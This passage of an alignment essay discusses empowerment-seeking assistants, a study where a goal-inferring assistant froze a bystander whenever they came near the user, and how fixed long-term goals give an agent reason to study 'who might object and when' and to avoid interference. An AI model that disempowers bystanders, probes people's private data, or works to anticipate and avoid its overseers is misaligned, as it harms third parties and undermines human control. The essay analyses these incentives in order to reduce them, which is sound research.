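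*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Its method trains an assistant to complete only the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. The method takes code written by people or models and keeps the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and each token has a 95% chance of being right, the assistant learns to suggest four tokens, because five would have only a 77% chance of all being right.

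In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.1% of them. The untrained model made 333, and people accepted 6.2%. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant. The programmers were solving short competition-style problems, so we don't know how well the assistant would work in ordinary jobs.

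The coding assistant doesn't need to know what the programmer is trying to build, but it relies on a language model's predictions of what people write next, which is still a model of people, though not of any particular programmer. Ellis and colleagues suggest that such agents could eventually take predictable actions on a person's behalf. To do that for Harriet, Robbie would need to know her routine well, and reading her messages would be a good way to learn it.

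An empowering assistant must also know what a person is able to do. Myers and colleagues assume their assistant can see the human's actions, though they acknowledge this may be difficult in practice. Robbie needs to know whether Harriet can afford the deposits before keeping two rooms open for her, and whether she drives before offering her a hotel in the countryside. Although it has less reason to study her tastes, it has more reason to study her money, health and diary, which she may consider more private.

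Other people can lose options too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander on small simulated grids with movable boxes. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns. The goal-inferring assistant did this whenever the bystander moved near the user, perhaps because it treated those movements as interference.

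Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise, but the user earned less. This approach also requires someone to decide how much each person's options count, and the assistant has to know what each bystander can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a way to combine power fairly across many people and over time. If Robbie applied it to every guest competing for the last room, it would have to learn something about all of them.

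### Narrow tasks with fixed goals

The simplest way to reduce the value of private information to an agent is to give it a job that doesn't depend on that information. If Harriet tells Robbie always to book the plain room, Robbie gains nothing by learning her tastes. The result is worth 20 to her, compared with 26 if Robbie asks whether she would like the expensive room and 28 if it knows her exact valuation. Losing 6 or 8 per booking may be acceptable to someone who travels twice a year, but over fifty bookings she would lose 300 to 400.

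Harriet could recover some of this by writing a better rule, such as "take the expensive room if it has a bath and costs less than £150". She then decides exactly what to disclose, and Robbie has no reason to find out why she likes baths. But she has to spell out what Robbie would otherwise have learned, and her rule will miss cases. If the bath turns out to be down the corridor and shared with other guests, Robbie will book the room anyway.

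A fixed goal also brings back the incentive to avoid interference, so the task has to be limited in time and scope as well as precise. Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* uses the term "Bounded Thing" for an AI designed to do one task, or one kind of task, without destroying the world. A robot with ten minutes to book one room has little to gain from a long study of the person who might stop it, while a robot minimising a company's travel budget for ten years has more reason to learn who might object and when.

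Some valuable tasks can be specified without reference to anyone's preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant's examples are proving theorems and manufacturing things atom by atom. They add that somebody still has to work out how to use the results to create a future people want. If people did that themselves, the AI would need less information about them, but they would be left with much of the difficult work.

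Today, however, narrow tasks are usually given to general models. The agents that *BioStudyBench* tested on biomedical studies, for example, were general models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A general model told to book the cheapest room has no reason to use its knowledge of people for that task, but it still has that knowledge. If it is next told to book something Harriet would love, her messages become useful again, so it matters whether the model still has access to them.
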